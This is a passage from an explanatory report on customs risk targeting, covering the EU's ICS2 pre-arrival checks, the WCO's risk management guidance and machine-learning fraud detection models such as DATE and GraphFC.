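| Request for high-risk cargo screening | Customs has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious threat to an aircraft | Screen the consignment to the stricter standard before loading, or show that someone already has, and report the result |
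| Do not load | Customs has reasonable grounds to consider the goods a threat so serious that it must act at once | Keep the goods off the aircraft or ship |

Customs authorities can request information about cargo on any form of transport. They can request screening only for air cargo, and can send "do not load" messages only for air cargo and for sea containers on long routes. For goods on a lorry or train, their only other option is to check them at the border or further along the route.

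A request for information can ask the trader to add to the declaration or amend it. DG TAXUD gives the example of a postcode declared as "NA" for a recipient in a country that uses postcodes, where the analyst would ask for the real one. In another example, the analyst can't find the recipient, "Qwerty 55", in the company register, so the trader has to amend the name. Customs should send each question to the company that has the answer, which is normally the forwarder for questions about the recipient and the airline for questions about the master air waybill.

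The trader always has to reply, if only to explain why the information is unavailable. In the pre-arrival round, the cargo can keep moving while the reply is pending, unless customs orders otherwise. The analyst may find the reply insufficient and ask again. If no adequate answer comes, the analyst has to decide with the information available, and may order an inspection or a penalty. Some companies avoid many of these exchanges by giving customs access to their computer systems, which the analyst can search before asking anything.

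A trader replying to a screening request must list two to nine screening methods on the form and name the authorised person responsible for the screening.

When customs decides that a sea container must not be loaded, it sends a "do not load" message and follows up by telephone and e-mail, and the carrier has to confirm that the container has stayed ashore. If customs makes this decision more than 24 hours after the filing, it sends no such message and instead recommends checking the container on arrival. Intelligence that comes in on the second day therefore cannot trigger this strongest measure and can lead only to an inspection in Europe.

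### Twelve cartons of bicycle lamps

Suppose a company in Bangkok is sending twelve cartons of bicycle lamps to a shop in Lyon. A forwarder puts them on a flight to Frankfurt, which takes about eleven hours. German customs does the analysis because Germany is the country of first entry, and France is also involved. The example is invented, but the steps follow the published rules.

1. **The stop word.** The forwarder files the minimum data before loading and describes the goods as "spare parts". ICS2 rejects the filing. The forwarder tries again with "bicycle lamps with rechargeable batteries", and ICS2 accepts it.

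2. **The request for information.** The automated check produces a hit because the shop's address has no street number. An analyst in Germany asks for the full address, and the forwarder gets it from the shop and sends it.

3. **The screening request.** The full address produces no hit of its own. But the analyst has a recent report of fire-bombs hidden in small battery-powered goods from Bangkok, and the sender has never shipped to Europe before. The analyst orders high-risk screening. The forwarder has the cartons X-rayed and swabbed for traces of explosives, and reports that both tests were clear. If the X-ray had shown wiring that did not belong in a lamp, German customs could have sent a "do not load" message and the cartons would have stayed in Bangkok.

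4. **The full declaration.** The airline loads the cartons and files its data on the flight. At least four hours before landing, ICS2 has the complete declaration and the wider analysis begins. This time there is a hit because the commodity code is the one for bicycle saddles. The analyst asks for an amendment. The forwarder corrects the code and quotes the reference number of the request, since customs would otherwise treat the request as unanswered.

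5. **The notice.** The correction restarts the analysis, which now produces no hits. ICS2 sends the airline the notice that the assessment is complete.

When the plane lands, the airline notifies customs of the arrival and presents the goods. French officers could still open the cartons in Lyon if they had their own reason to.

### How this differs from a points score

Under the US system, the bicycle lamps might have scored points for the incomplete address, the new sender, the wrong code and the intelligence report, and ended up in the high-risk band. In ICS2 the analyst dealt with each doubt separately, asking the forwarder for the missing street number and requesting a scan because of the fire-bomb report. Once the forwarder had supplied the number, the address no longer affected the case.

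Asking questions suits cases where bad paperwork is the main problem. The small, inexperienced importer in the American example scored 70 points for being new to the trade, and customs might have cleared that importer by asking a few questions, without opening a container. Questions take customs little work compared with an inspection. They are much less useful against a competent smuggler, who will have a real postcode and a plausible invoice ready.

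A list of hits also does not rank cases. An analyst with forty cases and time for ten has to decide which to take first, and the published ICS2 documents do not describe a method for doing so. ICS2 and the American system may be more alike than they look. DG TAXUD's guidance begins after the automated check has produced its hits, and a national customs service could well be using a points score to produce them. American officers also research a shipment before they act on its score. The clearest difference is that ICS2 has a standard set of questions that traders must answer, built into the same system as the data.

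### How far ICS2 is in force

ICS2 came into use in three releases. The first, on 15 March 2021, covered postal and express parcels arriving by air, and required only the minimum data before loading. The second, on 1 March 2023, extended the system to all air cargo and required the full declaration. The third began on 3 June 2024 with sea and inland waterway carriers. It expanded to forwarders' data on sea cargo that December, and to road and rail from 1 April 2025, with extra time for some countries and companies.

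ICS2 now covers every form of transport. According to the European Commission, every consignment entering the EU since 1 June 2026 should have a valid declaration. In some countries, road and rail operators can file it with their transit declaration instead of sending it directly to ICS2.

The Commission credits the system with several large seizures in 2025, including more than 2 tonnes of cocaine from Ecuador at the port of Valencia, and nearly 2 tonnes of cannabis and over 360 kg of cocaine at Luxembourg airport. In Denmark, a missing declaration pointed officers to a suspected scheme to evade alcohol duty, just as a chip's failure to report might point to diversion. The Commission selected these successes and gives no figures for consignments that analysts stopped unnecessarily or missed, so the list shows that ICS2 data can lead to smugglers but not how often it does.

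### What the customs reform settles

On 16 September 2026 the EU adopted a new customs code to replace its main customs law, the 2013 Union Customs Code (EUR-Lex, *Regulation*, 2026). The new Code came into force on 20 September, but most of it will apply only from September 2027. Until then, the old Code governs customs controls.

The Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) finds "significant shortcomings" in the present framework and attributes uneven controls to them. The reform adds a layer of risk analysis at EU level. A new EU Customs Authority, based in Lille, will analyse data from all member countries and send control recommendations to national customs services. The Council expects it to have about 285 staff.

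National services will still decide whether to carry out a control. Under the "comply or explain" principle, they will have to follow the authority's recommendation or give it their reasons for not doing so. The authority must weigh the severity of the risk against the effect on trade and on each country's resources. If a customs office cannot handle all the recommendations it receives, the authority has to manage their number. This is the closest the new Code comes to ranking cases centrally, but the Code does not specify a method. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules for "comply or explain", including what a country must do when it declines a recommendation.

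The analysis will draw on a new EU Customs Data Hub, which is due to replace the separate national and EU customs systems in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2028 | Online sellers of imported goods must use the hub |
| 1 March 2031 | Other importers and exporters may use it |
| 1 March 2034 | All importers and exporters must use it |

The Commission may do the authority's risk-management work itself until 30 June 2028. According to the European Commission (2026), some of the authority's activities will start in 2027. The law provides for central risk analysis, but the work has hardly begun, and for some years the authority will see only part of the trade through the hub.

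The new Code also keeps random checks separate from risk-based ones. Its article on general principles has customs base its choice of targets "primarily on automated risk analysis". A later article, which applies without prejudice to the risk-management rules, allows customs authorities to carry out "any customs controls they consider necessary, including random controls". An officer can therefore open a box that matched no risk criterion. The 2013 Code similarly exempts random checks from its rule that controls should rest mainly on risk analysis.

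The new text lists random controls among the methods of identifying risks but sets no minimum number or share of them. It requires customs services to record the results of every control, random or risk-based, in the hub.

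## What does the World Customs Organization advise?

The World Customs Organization (WCO) advises customs authorities to work out which risks matter most, describe in writing how each one shows up in trade data, and inspect the shipments that fit. It also advises them to revise the descriptions based on what officers find. The WCO's public guidance does not recommend specific weights, a cut-off score for inspection, or a share of shipments to check at random.

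The WCO has 187 members, according to Freight News' *World Customs Organization releases latest illicit trade report*. Its Council, where the heads of customs services meet, approves new tools and guidelines each year. The WCO's main guidance on targeting is the Customs Risk Management Compendium. It first came out in 2011 and had grown to more than 800 pages by May 2024, according to the WCO (2024). Volume 1 is public and covers the organisation of risk management. Volume 2 holds the practical manuals, such as model risk profiles and indicators for sea, air and land cargo. The WCO restricts it to members because it contains "enforcement sensitive" material.

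The Compendium is advice that members are not obliged to follow. The WCO describes the method as flexible enough to suit each member's conditions. The binding rules are much shorter and are in two treaties, the Revised Kyoto Convention on customs procedures and the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement. Guidance can still shape practice without legal force. In a case study for the 2011 edition, Argentina's customs service reported that it followed the Kyoto guidelines even though the country's parliament had not yet approved the treaty.

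### The risk management cycle

The cycle starts with the context, which covers the authority's goals, its staff and powers, and how much risk it will accept. The WCO gives the example of an invented Country X, whose customs chief holds a workshop for the heads of four divisions and their deputies. Three of the heads circulate reports beforehand on seizures, court cases, trade statistics and examinations. The group agrees that its objectives are to collect revenue, protect the community and keep trade moving.

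Country X's managers next identify nine risks, including fraud, narcotics, counterfeit goods, poor coordination with other agencies and computer failure. They then analyse how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, and evaluate it against criteria they have already set. The result is a risk register, a ranked list in which each risk has an owner who is responsible for it.

The owner then chooses whether to tolerate the risk, treat it by making it less likely or less harmful, or transfer it to someone else, such as another agency. The 2011 edition had a fourth option, to terminate the activity that causes the risk. The current web edition, the WCO's *Risk management in the customs context*, omits this option, perhaps because a customs service cannot stop handling imports. The web edition adds a step early in the cycle for collecting information from other customs services, border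 agencies and private companies.

The last step of the cycle is monitoring and review. Managers use evidence such as surveys and random checks to judge whether their assumptions still hold and whether the treatments worked. The WCO advises repeating the analysis regularly, once a year for an organisation or unit, and recording the reasons for each decision.

### Rating the risk of drug smuggling

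Country X's managers rate each risk as high, medium or low on two scales. The WCO suggests these meanings:

| Rating | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than a 20% chance, or it has happened in the past 12 months | A severe community, economic or political crisis |
| Medium | Less than a 20% chance, or it happened one to three years ago | Disrupted work and harm to the community or business |
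| Low | Less than a 5% chance, or it has not happened for three years or more | Minor delays that staff can absorb |

A second table combines the two ratings into one level of risk:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High consequence** | Medium | High | High |
| **Medium consequence** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low consequence** | Low | Low | Medium |

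The managers give narcotics a high likelihood and a medium consequence, so the overall risk is high. The head of community protection and security becomes the risk's owner and must write a thorough plan to reduce it. Counterfeit goods have a medium likelihood and a low consequence, so the overall risk is low. Country X will tolerate the risk after a campaign to raise public awareness. Computer failure is unlikely but serious, so the managers rate it a medium risk and transfer that risk to an outside provider.

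The published example also shows, probably by accident, how easily such ratings change. At the analysis step, the managers give weapons of mass destruction a low likelihood and a high consequence, which would make them a medium risk. At the next step, the entry is "illegal importation of weapons and ammunition", with a medium consequence and a low overall risk, and Country X decides to tolerate it. The rating for staff competence also rises between the two steps. The WCO explains neither change. The current edition marks its scales "for illustration purposes only".

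A finer version in the Compendium rates likelihood and consequence on five levels each and multiplies the two ratings. A likely event (4) with a major consequence (4) scores 16, which is extreme. Scores of 10 to 15 are high, 5 to 9 medium and 1 to 4 low. A rare event with a severe consequence scores 5, the same as an almost certain event with a minimal consequence.

That equality is hard to defend. On one of the WCO's probability scales, an almost certain event has a chance of more than 1 in 10 and a rare one a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less. The average loss from a risk is its probability times its harm, so the two would be equal only if the rare, severe event did at least 1,000 times as much damage. Multiplying the levels does not give an average loss, because they are only ranks. This would matter for chips because smuggled loads vary widely in size, and a five-point scale for consequence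 would hide much of that variation.

### From a risk to a shipment

The workshop in Country X makes drugs a higher priority than counterfeit goods, but that ranking doesn't show customs officers which containers to open on a given day. The WCO's method for choosing containers uses indicators, profiles and targeting. Volume 2 covers these in detail, and the Compendium's public glossary defines them.

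A risk indicator is a criterion that officers use with others to help select movements that may break customs law. ASEAN's *Risk Indicators* (2020), a training module from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, lists examples such as unusual routing, a suspect address, a vague description, goods that seem undervalued, and a weight too high for the declared contents. A risk profile describes a set of risks and can include a fixed combination of indicators. Targeting means choosing a particular consignment, passenger, vehicle or company to examine or audit, using profiles, document checks, observation and questioning.

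"Selectivity" is sometimes a synonym for targeting, but customs officials also use it for the automated part of the work. *Customs Modernization Handbook* (Wilcox-Daugherty, 2018), a guide for the US Agency for International Development, describes a system that passes each declaration through four "selectivity filters", made up of international, national, regional and local profiles, with some random selection at each level.

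Suppose officers suspect that a gang is hiding cocaine in frozen fruit. Their profile might combine three indicators: a port where other services have recently seized cocaine, an importer less than a year old, and a container heavier than the declared fruit should be. The computer flags a container that matches all three. An officer reads the documents, finds that the importer's address is a private flat, and picks the container for a scan. The officer's choice is the targeting. An indicator is much like a rule in the American system, but a profile requires a particular combination of indicators, whereas a points total can reach the high band through many different combinations of rules.

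A profile should also specify what officers must do about a match and how long the profile will stay active, according to ASEAN's *Risk Assessment, Profiling and Targeting* (2020). The WCO's *Risk Management Guide* (2003), a forerunner of the Compendium, adds that it should record the results and an evaluation of them. An end date is useful because smugglers adapt. The ASEAN document warns that a smuggling pattern will change once customs has described it. It advises officers to ask after each seizure who escaped arrest, whether the method is new, and whether they followed false leads unnecessarily.

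All of this depends on officers reporting what they find, including when they find nothing. *Risk Assessment, Profiling and Targeting* (2013), a set of WCO training slides, acknowledges that this is "not always done properly". The slides present profiles as a replacement for both universal and random examination, but the Compendium keeps random sampling to measure how well traders comply.

### Matching the response to the trader

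The Compendium's compliance model sorts traders by their willingness to obey the rules:

| Trader | WCO's name for the response | What customs might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to comply | Voluntary compliance | Simplify procedures, give advice, make occasional random checks |
| Tries to comply but sometimes fails | Assisted compliance | Give specific guidance and run a programme of audits |
| Avoids complying where possible | Directed compliance | Use surveillance, full audits and sometimes prosecution |
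| Deliberately breaks the rules | Enforced compliance | Search cargo, investigate and prosecute |

The aim is to move traders towards the top of the table by making compliance easy and by catching and punishing enough offenders to make the threat of punishment credible. Each trader who moves up frees inspectors to look at someone else. Guidance could also teach an inexperienced importer to get the paperwork right on future shipments, which opening one container would not do.

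Customs cannot observe a trader's willingness to comply. It sees only filings and the results of past checks, and a competent smuggler's filings look like those of a trader who wants to comply. Smugglers therefore have good reason to try to be placed in the group with the fewest inspections, and random checks on that group are the model's main protection against this. The IMF's *Developing a Risk-Based Compliance Improvement Plan for Customs Administrations* instead sorts traders by the value of their business and their level of risk, and customs can at least take the value directly from its own records.

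The same model could help with chip-tracking alerts. A reminder letter might settle an out-of-place alert caused by late paperwork, but it would only warn a shell company that had sent its chips to China. An authority would need some evidence of which case it faced before choosing between a letter and a visit.

### What the WCO has added since 2023

The 2023 edition added sections on cleaning data and detecting anomalies in it, and case studies on AI and on insiders who help smugglers at ports and airports, according to *Promoting risk management* by Hiraki (2025), who manages the WCO's work in this area.

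Anomaly detection searches for records that differ from the usual pattern, such as a shipment of shoes that weighs five times as much per carton as other shoe shipments. It can work without a store of confirmed violations, which would suit a new chip-tracking system with few proven cases. But an unusual record often has an innocent cause, so each anomaly needs checking. Data cleaning means correcting errors before the analysis. If one importer appears under three spellings, a computer may treat it as three companies with no history. The WCO expects AI to help with cleaning and with finding smuggling patterns in past cases.

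Hiraki announced a further edition for June 2025, with techniques for postal and express consignments and examples of AI that analyzes X-ray images of cargo. Freight News (2026) reported that in March 2026 the WCO's Enforcement Committee endorsed a new chapter on risk indicators for general aviation (private and business flights) and an updated chapter on post and express parcels. Both chapters still needed the Council's final approval.

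### What the treaties require

The Revised Kyoto Convention, in force since 2006, requires customs to use risk management, and to use risk analysis to decide which people and goods to examine and how thoroughly. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, goes further. Article 7.4, which the WTO's *Measure 7.4* sets out in full, requires each WTO member to have a risk management system for customs control "to the extent possible". Members must concentrate controls on high-risk consignments and release low-risk ones faster, and they "may" also select consignments at random.

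Members must choose shipments by "appropriate selectivity criteria". The article's examples are the tariff code, the nature and description of the goods, the country of origin, the country of shipment, the value, the trader's compliance record and the type of transport. The system must also avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" and disguised restrictions on trade. Since the country of origin is on the list, customs can treat countries differently, but presumably it needs a reason, such as a record of seizures. An officer who must cite a written criterion also has less freedom to delay a shipment in order to get a bribe. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, links border delays to bribes for faster treatment.

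Article 7.4 covers customs control of consignments, so it probably would not bind an authority that ranked alerts about chips already installed abroad. The same objection could still arise if the ranking gave extra weight to every alert from Malaysia. The authority would want to show that it based the extra weight on evidence of diversion there.

Wilcox-Daugherty argues for concentrating controls, citing an unnamed country that scanned trucks at random. At three locations, it selected 60% of arriving trucks, 51,000 in all, for scanning and reported 78 discrepancies, or about one per 650 trucks scanned. The case shows how little untargeted scanning can find, but not how many discrepancies a targeted system would have found in the same traffic.

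### What the guidance leaves open

The WCO mentions that a computer system may score risks from 1 to 100, but does not explain in its public guidance how many points to give each indicator. Volume 2 contains model profiles and may have more detail. An authority new to targeting would have to set its first weights by judgement.

Each authority also sets its own thresholds. The WCO gives 95% as an example of an acceptable compliance rate. Below that, customs would look more closely at particular countries and then at particular importers. A 95% threshold might suit errors in tariff codes, but in the invented chip example only 0.2% of sites diverted chips, so it would never have prompted any action.

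More practically, Wilcox-Daugherty advises analysts to know how many examinations each cargo office can handle. An authority could then set its threshold so that the number of flagged cases matches that capacity. The handbook also recommends tracking the share of examinations that find a significant discrepancy, a measure close to precision, and then adjusting the criteria or the number of examinations. That share does not measure violations in cargo that nobody opened.

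Random checks could fill that gap, but none of the WCO's public guidance, Article 7.4, or the EU's new customs code sets a minimum for them. Every random check uses an inspection that could have gone to a high-scoring shipment, and each authority has to decide how many to do.

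## How do customs authorities combine rules with machine learning?

Most customs authorities use written rules to choose which shipments to inspect. Some add machine learning models, which estimate a shipment's risk from the results of past inspections. An authority can combine the two by letting a rule override the model, feeding rule hits into the model, counting the model's output as one rule in a points score, or giving each method its own share of the inspections. In tests on past declarations, models have done very well in some countries and poorly in others. Customs services publish much less about how well models perform in daily use.

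### What rules and models each do well

Rules let officers act on a new tip at once and explain their choice in one sentence to a colleague, an importer or a court. But according to *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020), rules break down when traders change their behaviour, depend on the judgement of the experts who write them, and take a lot of work to maintain.

A model can find risky combinations that no analyst has written a rule for. Low prices and new importers may each be common in honest trade, but the two together may often have meant fraud for one type of goods. An analyst can write a rule for that combination only after noticing it. The Nigerian records that Kim and colleagues studied contained about 165,000 importers and 6,000 goods codes, which makes almost a billion possible pairs, far more than analysts could check by hand.

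Models learn from past inspections, and most customs services inspect few shipments. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) cites data on 90 countries, of which about 40% physically inspect less than 5% of shipments. When the researchers trained models on different shares of one country's inspection results, performance held up fairly well with at least 30% of the results and dropped sharply below that. About 72% of the 90 countries inspect less than 30% of shipments.

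### Four ways to join them

In this invented example, a port receives 1,000 shipments a day and can examine 20. One shipment is a pallet of cordless drills from a supplier the importer has never used. The port's model estimates a 12% chance of a violation and ranks the drills 60th. That morning, an informant told officers that smugglers were using a particular warehouse, and the drills come from there.

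The port could let a rule override the model. Officers write a rule that sends everything from the warehouse to examination, so they open the drills, and the model's ranking fills the other 19 places. A tip then takes effect at once, even if the model rates the shipment as safe. But each overriding rule uses up examinations, so if officers leave rules from dozens of old tips running, the model may have no places left to fill.

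The port could also use rule hits as inputs to the model. Each rule becomes a yes/no column alongside columns such as weight and price, and the model learns from past inspections how much a hit matters. The warehouse rule is new and has no past results, so the drills would stay in 60th place. A broader column, recording whether a shipment matches any tip from the past month, would help because the model can learn from how earlier tips turned out. Its estimate for the drills might then rise to 40% and their rank to seventh, and officers would open them.

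In a points score like the American one, the model's output can be one weighted rule among several. Suppose each percentage point of estimated risk is worth one point. The drills get 12 points from the model, 45 for the tip and 15 for the new supplier, a total of 72. The cut-offs from the garden furniture example put them in the medium band, so an officer must review the data but may release them. The port may also be counting the new supplier twice, because it has probably already raised the model's estimate.

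With separate queues, each method gets a fixed share of the inspections. The port might give 12 places to the model's highest-ranked shipments, five to rule hits and three to shipments chosen at random. The drills rank too low for the model's queue, but they are among eight shipments that hit rules that day. An officer has to pick five of the eight, and the fresh tip is a good reason to include the drills. Managers can also compare the queues. If the model's queue finds a violation in one examination out of four and the rules queue in one out of ten, they have a reason to move places from the rules queue to the model's. On a quiet day, though, some of a queue's places may go to weak cases. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version of this in which some inspections go to shipments whose predictions are uncertain.

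An authority can use several of these methods at once. All four need a model trained on inspection results. A chip-tracking authority would have no such results at first, so it would have to start with rules alone.

### How the DATE model works

The best-documented customs model is DATE, short for Dual Attentive Tree-aware Embedding. Researchers in South Korea and Taiwan built it with the WCO and the Nigeria Customs Service and published it in 2020. It is mainly meant to detect undervaluation, where an importer understates the value of goods to pay less duty. The team also included false goods codes and false countries of origin, but not goods smuggled in without a declaration.

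For each declaration, the model uses the importer, broker, country, customs office, goods code, quantity, weight, value and tax due. The researchers added ratios, such as value per kilogram and tax as a share of value, and yes/no risk flags, such as one for importers in the worst tenth by past fraud. These flags work like simple rules, so DATE is an example of using rule hits as model inputs.

The model then works in three steps.

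1. **Decision trees propose combinations.** A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as "Is the weight over 100 kg?" followed by "Is the quantity over five?" Each path through the questions is a combination of features. DATE has 100 trees of up to four questions each, and the training process builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Every declaration follows one path in each tree, so it ends up with 100 combinations.

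2. **An attention mechanism weights the combinations.** The model represents each combination as a list of 16 numbers, and does the same for the importer and the goods code. It first adjusts the combinations in the light of one another. It then gives each combination *i* a relevance score *a*ᵢ, which depends on the importer and the goods code, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

   *weight*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ) ÷ [exp(*a*₁) + exp(*a*₂) + … + exp(*a*₁₀₀)]

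If there were only two combinations, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be 88% and 12%. A low price per kilogram might count heavily for used cars but hardly at all for gravel. The model adds up the weighted combinations to summarize the declaration.

3. **Two outputs make the predictions.** From the summary, the importer and the goods code, the model estimates the probability of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would recover. Training reduces the errors in both predictions together, with the duty error counting ten times as much in the standard setting.

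WCO (2020) compares the model to the head of a targeting centre with 100 risk analysts. The head gives more attention to reports that agree with many others and to reports from analysts who know the importer or the type of goods.

### What DATE found in Nigerian records

Nigeria was a good place to test the model because customs officers there inspected nearly every import, so almost every declaration had a known result. The data covered about 1.9 million declarations from 2013 to 2017. The researchers trained the model on the first four years and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. They then compared ways of choosing the 1% of declarations to inspect:

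| Method of choosing 1% of declarations | Precision | Share of all fraud found | Share of recoverable duty found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Importers with the worst records | 11.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Anomaly detection without fraud results | 5.6% | 2.5% | 14.3% |
| Decision trees alone | 90.0% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| DATE, ranked by probability of fraud | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
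| DATE, ranked by expected duty | 82.3% | 36.6% | 49.3% |

About 2,560 of the roughly 2,760 declarations chosen by DATE's fraud ranking were fraudulent. The paper's abstract reports 92.7% precision and 49.3% of the revenue together, but each figure comes from a different ranking. The decision trees alone were almost as precise as DATE. The attention mechanism and the second output mainly increased the duty identified, because DATE was better at finding the frauds worth the most.

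Inspecting 5% of declarations would have found 86.5% of the fraud, at a precision of 38.8%. That drop in precision is mostly unavoidable. Only 2.24% of declarations were fraudulent, so even a perfect ranking would have had a precision below 45% at that inspection rate.

Nigeria's system could not supply the values that importers had first declared on fraudulent declarations, so the researchers used the values that customs had corrected after inspection. These were on average 66% higher than the values of honest declarations, so the model may have learned to spot the correction instead of the fraud. The researchers reran the test with the values and taxes of fraudulent declarations cut by about 40%. Precision at 1% stayed above 92%, though at 5% the share of duty found fell from 84% to about 77%. This check is reassuring but incomplete, because cutting value and tax by the same proportion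 doesn't change the ratio between them, which was one of the model's inputs.

The WCO and Nigerian customs began a live pilot in March 2020 at the ports of Tin Can, in Lagos, and Onne, near Port Harcourt. The first phase was to compare predictions with inspection results. In the second, officers would see the predictions before inspecting, and in the third, customs would cut the number of inspections. The researchers later wrote that during the pilot they found that changes in trade over time "could be fatal to the model performance".

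### Learning from few inspections with GraphFC

Few customs services inspect as much as Nigeria did. GraphFC was a 2023 attempt to deal with that by also using declarations that nobody had inspected. These declarations show which importers bring in which goods, at what prices and weights, but not which shipments were fraudulent.

GraphFC builds a network that links each declaration to a hub for its importer and another for its goods code. Hubs keep the network small, since 1,000 declarations from one importer need only 1,000 links to a hub, while linking every pair would take 499,500. The model first trains on all the declarations, learning to give similar representations to those close together in the network. It then trains on the inspected ones to predict fraud and recoverable duty, as DATE does. When it assesses a new declaration, it also draws on earlier ones with the same importer or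 goods code.

Singh and colleagues tested it on import data from three unnamed countries. To imitate a service that inspects 5% of its imports, they hid 95% of the inspection results during training. This table shows the precision when customs inspects the top 1% of the ranking:

| Country | Share of declarations that are fraudulent | DATE, all results | DATE, 5% of results | GraphFC, all results | GraphFC, 5% of results |
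|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| B | 4.1% | 93.7% | 15.2% | 96.3% | 40.1% |
| C | 8.2% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 86.9% |

GraphFC did much better than DATE in country B, somewhat better in country C, and no better in country A. About half of the importers in country B's test were new to the model, compared with 5% in country C. GraphFC can assess a new importer through other declarations with the same goods code. Its precision on country B's new importers was 53.9%, compared with 6.6% for DATE, but DATE did slightly better on new importers in country A.

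Results varied more between countries than between models. With every inspection result available, both models had a precision of less than 9% in country A, so a customs service can't assume that a figure from Nigeria will apply to its own trade. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers chose at random which results to keep. A real service mostly inspects shipments it already suspects, so its training data includes few ordinary shipments.

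### Models published in 2025

Several more recent models look for unusual trade and need no inspection results. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, applied three methods to 100,000 records from UN Comtrade, a public database of countries' trade statistics. One method grouped the records by value and weight, another flagged prices per kilogram far from the norm for the goods code, and the third was a rule that flagged vague words such as "mixtures". The model flagged 1,351 unusual prices. It sent the 1,288 that involved at least a kilogram of goods to a queue for customs review, and the rest to a queue for data errors.

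Bin Ramli also built a risk score by adding weighted parts, for example 70% for price and 30% for value. He then trained a second model to predict that score, and found that a vague description and a high value were the strongest predictors. He treats this as confirmation that smugglers use vague descriptions, but because the model was predicting his own score, the result is weak evidence of what smugglers do and mainly shows what drives the score.

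*Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) has the same problem. It reports an accuracy of 93.75%, but this measures how well a model sorted types of plastic into four market segments that another algorithm had already defined. It isn't the share of smuggled loads that the model would catch. The paper lists a comparison with May 2025 seizures at Port Klang in Malaysia as the next step.

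*Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) ranks unusual prices as a better sign of fraud than the amount traded, and recommends that customs weight them more heavily. All three studies could give officers ideas for rules. In the Nigerian test, though, 5.6% of the shipments the anomaly detector flagged were fraudulent, which was above the average rate but far below the 90% for decision trees trained on inspection results.

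### What customs services use

CBP uses AI in its cargo work, but little is public about how the AI affects which containers it inspects. The Loadstar, a logistics news site, reported that CBP had deployed 59 AI systems, more than any other part of DHS, which "now dictate which shipments clear ports". The number matches DHS's 2024 inventory of AI uses, but the claim that the systems dictate clearance goes further than official accounts. In written answers to the Senate Finance Committee in 2025, Rodney Scott, then the nominee to lead CBP, described the Automated Targeting System as a "decision support tool" that refers high-risk shipments to officers for inspection.

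DHS's inventory of AI uses also covers much more than cargo. In the latest one, published on 28 January 2026, law enforcement was the most common category, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), which highlights CBP's use of facial recognition. Accuracy figures are also scarce. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the contractor-built tools in an earlier inventory had performance information.

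*Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Supply Chain Management* (2025), a CBP presentation to a meeting of Asia-Pacific customs officials, lists anomaly detection, predictive targeting and risk assessment among the agency's uses of AI. It says that AI identifies high-risk shipments more accurately than traditional methods, but gives no figures.

AI for reading cargo scans is still at an early stage in the United States. A CBP official told the House Homeland Security Committee that the agency had algorithms on the southwest border to find anomalies in scans, but they were still "in training". In April 2026 CBP was asking companies for AI tools to analyse scan images, according to CDO Magazine's *US Customs and Border Protection Seeks AI Tools* (2026).

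The US government is also developing an AI-powered "detective border" against tariff evasion. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) describes a tool that would combine shipment data with routing histories, company ownership and signs of how much a factory can produce, so that factories exporting more than they could make would stand out. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much of the rerouted trade is illegal, so the tool would have to distinguish smuggling from ordinary changes in supply chains.

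This table lists systems in use in other countries. The first three are as Kim and colleagues described them in 2020, and the fourth comes from the WTO case study *Smarter Screening*.

| Country | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | IRM-PASS | Adds AI-based risk management to the national customs clearance system |
| Brazil | SISAM | Estimates error rates for different kinds of fraud and writes a report for the tax auditor |
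| New Zealand | Joint Border Analytics | Analyses cargo, passenger, mail and public data for risks such as undervaluation and drugs |
| Lithuania | DIRVA | Checks the quality of X-ray images, identifies vehicles and flags possible anomalies |

Lithuania, an EU member, has deployed a system that reads images but does not score declarations. Belgian customs has tested a model for detecting fraud, and researchers have built one from Dutch shipping records. Neither project shows that Belgium or the Netherlands uses a model to choose shipments.

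More than 90 countries run their customs on ASYCUDA, a United Nations system that supports simple rules, and Kim and colleagues designed DATE to build on it. The University of Technology Sydney's *Data-driven AI means smooth sailing for export carriers* describes a proof of concept that the university built with DHL Express and the Australian Border Force to speed up a carrier's own risk checks on outgoing shipments.

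### Explaining a model's choice

Customs officers may have to read dozens of documents, search hundreds of packages and calm an angry trader to inspect one shipment. Kim and colleagues argue that inspectors may resist a model that doesn't show why it chose a shipment. DATE can list the combinations of conditions with the highest weights. For one used Toyota declared at $16,863, it estimated a 98% probability of fraud, and one of the top combinations was a value above $1,912 with tax below 0.18% of that value. An officer can understand this as a tiny tax on an expensive car. For another Toyota, taxed at between 12% and 17% of its value, DATE estimated a 0.01% probability of fraud.

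Bin Ramli used another method, SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. It is based on a game theory method for sharing a payment among players. Suppose the port's model gives an average shipment a 2% chance of a violation and the drills a 12% chance. SHAP might attribute four of the extra ten percentage points to the new supplier and six to a low price. The officer would then know to check the price first, much as they would from a list of rule hits.

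These explanations describe how the model reached its estimate, but that estimate may rest on a pattern that has nothing to do with smuggling. A court could follow "the address matched a tip" more easily than a weighted list of 100 combinations. An authority that needs a simple reason for every inspection could use the model to find a pattern, have an analyst check it against past cases, and then write it as a rule.

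### The worry about lost expertise

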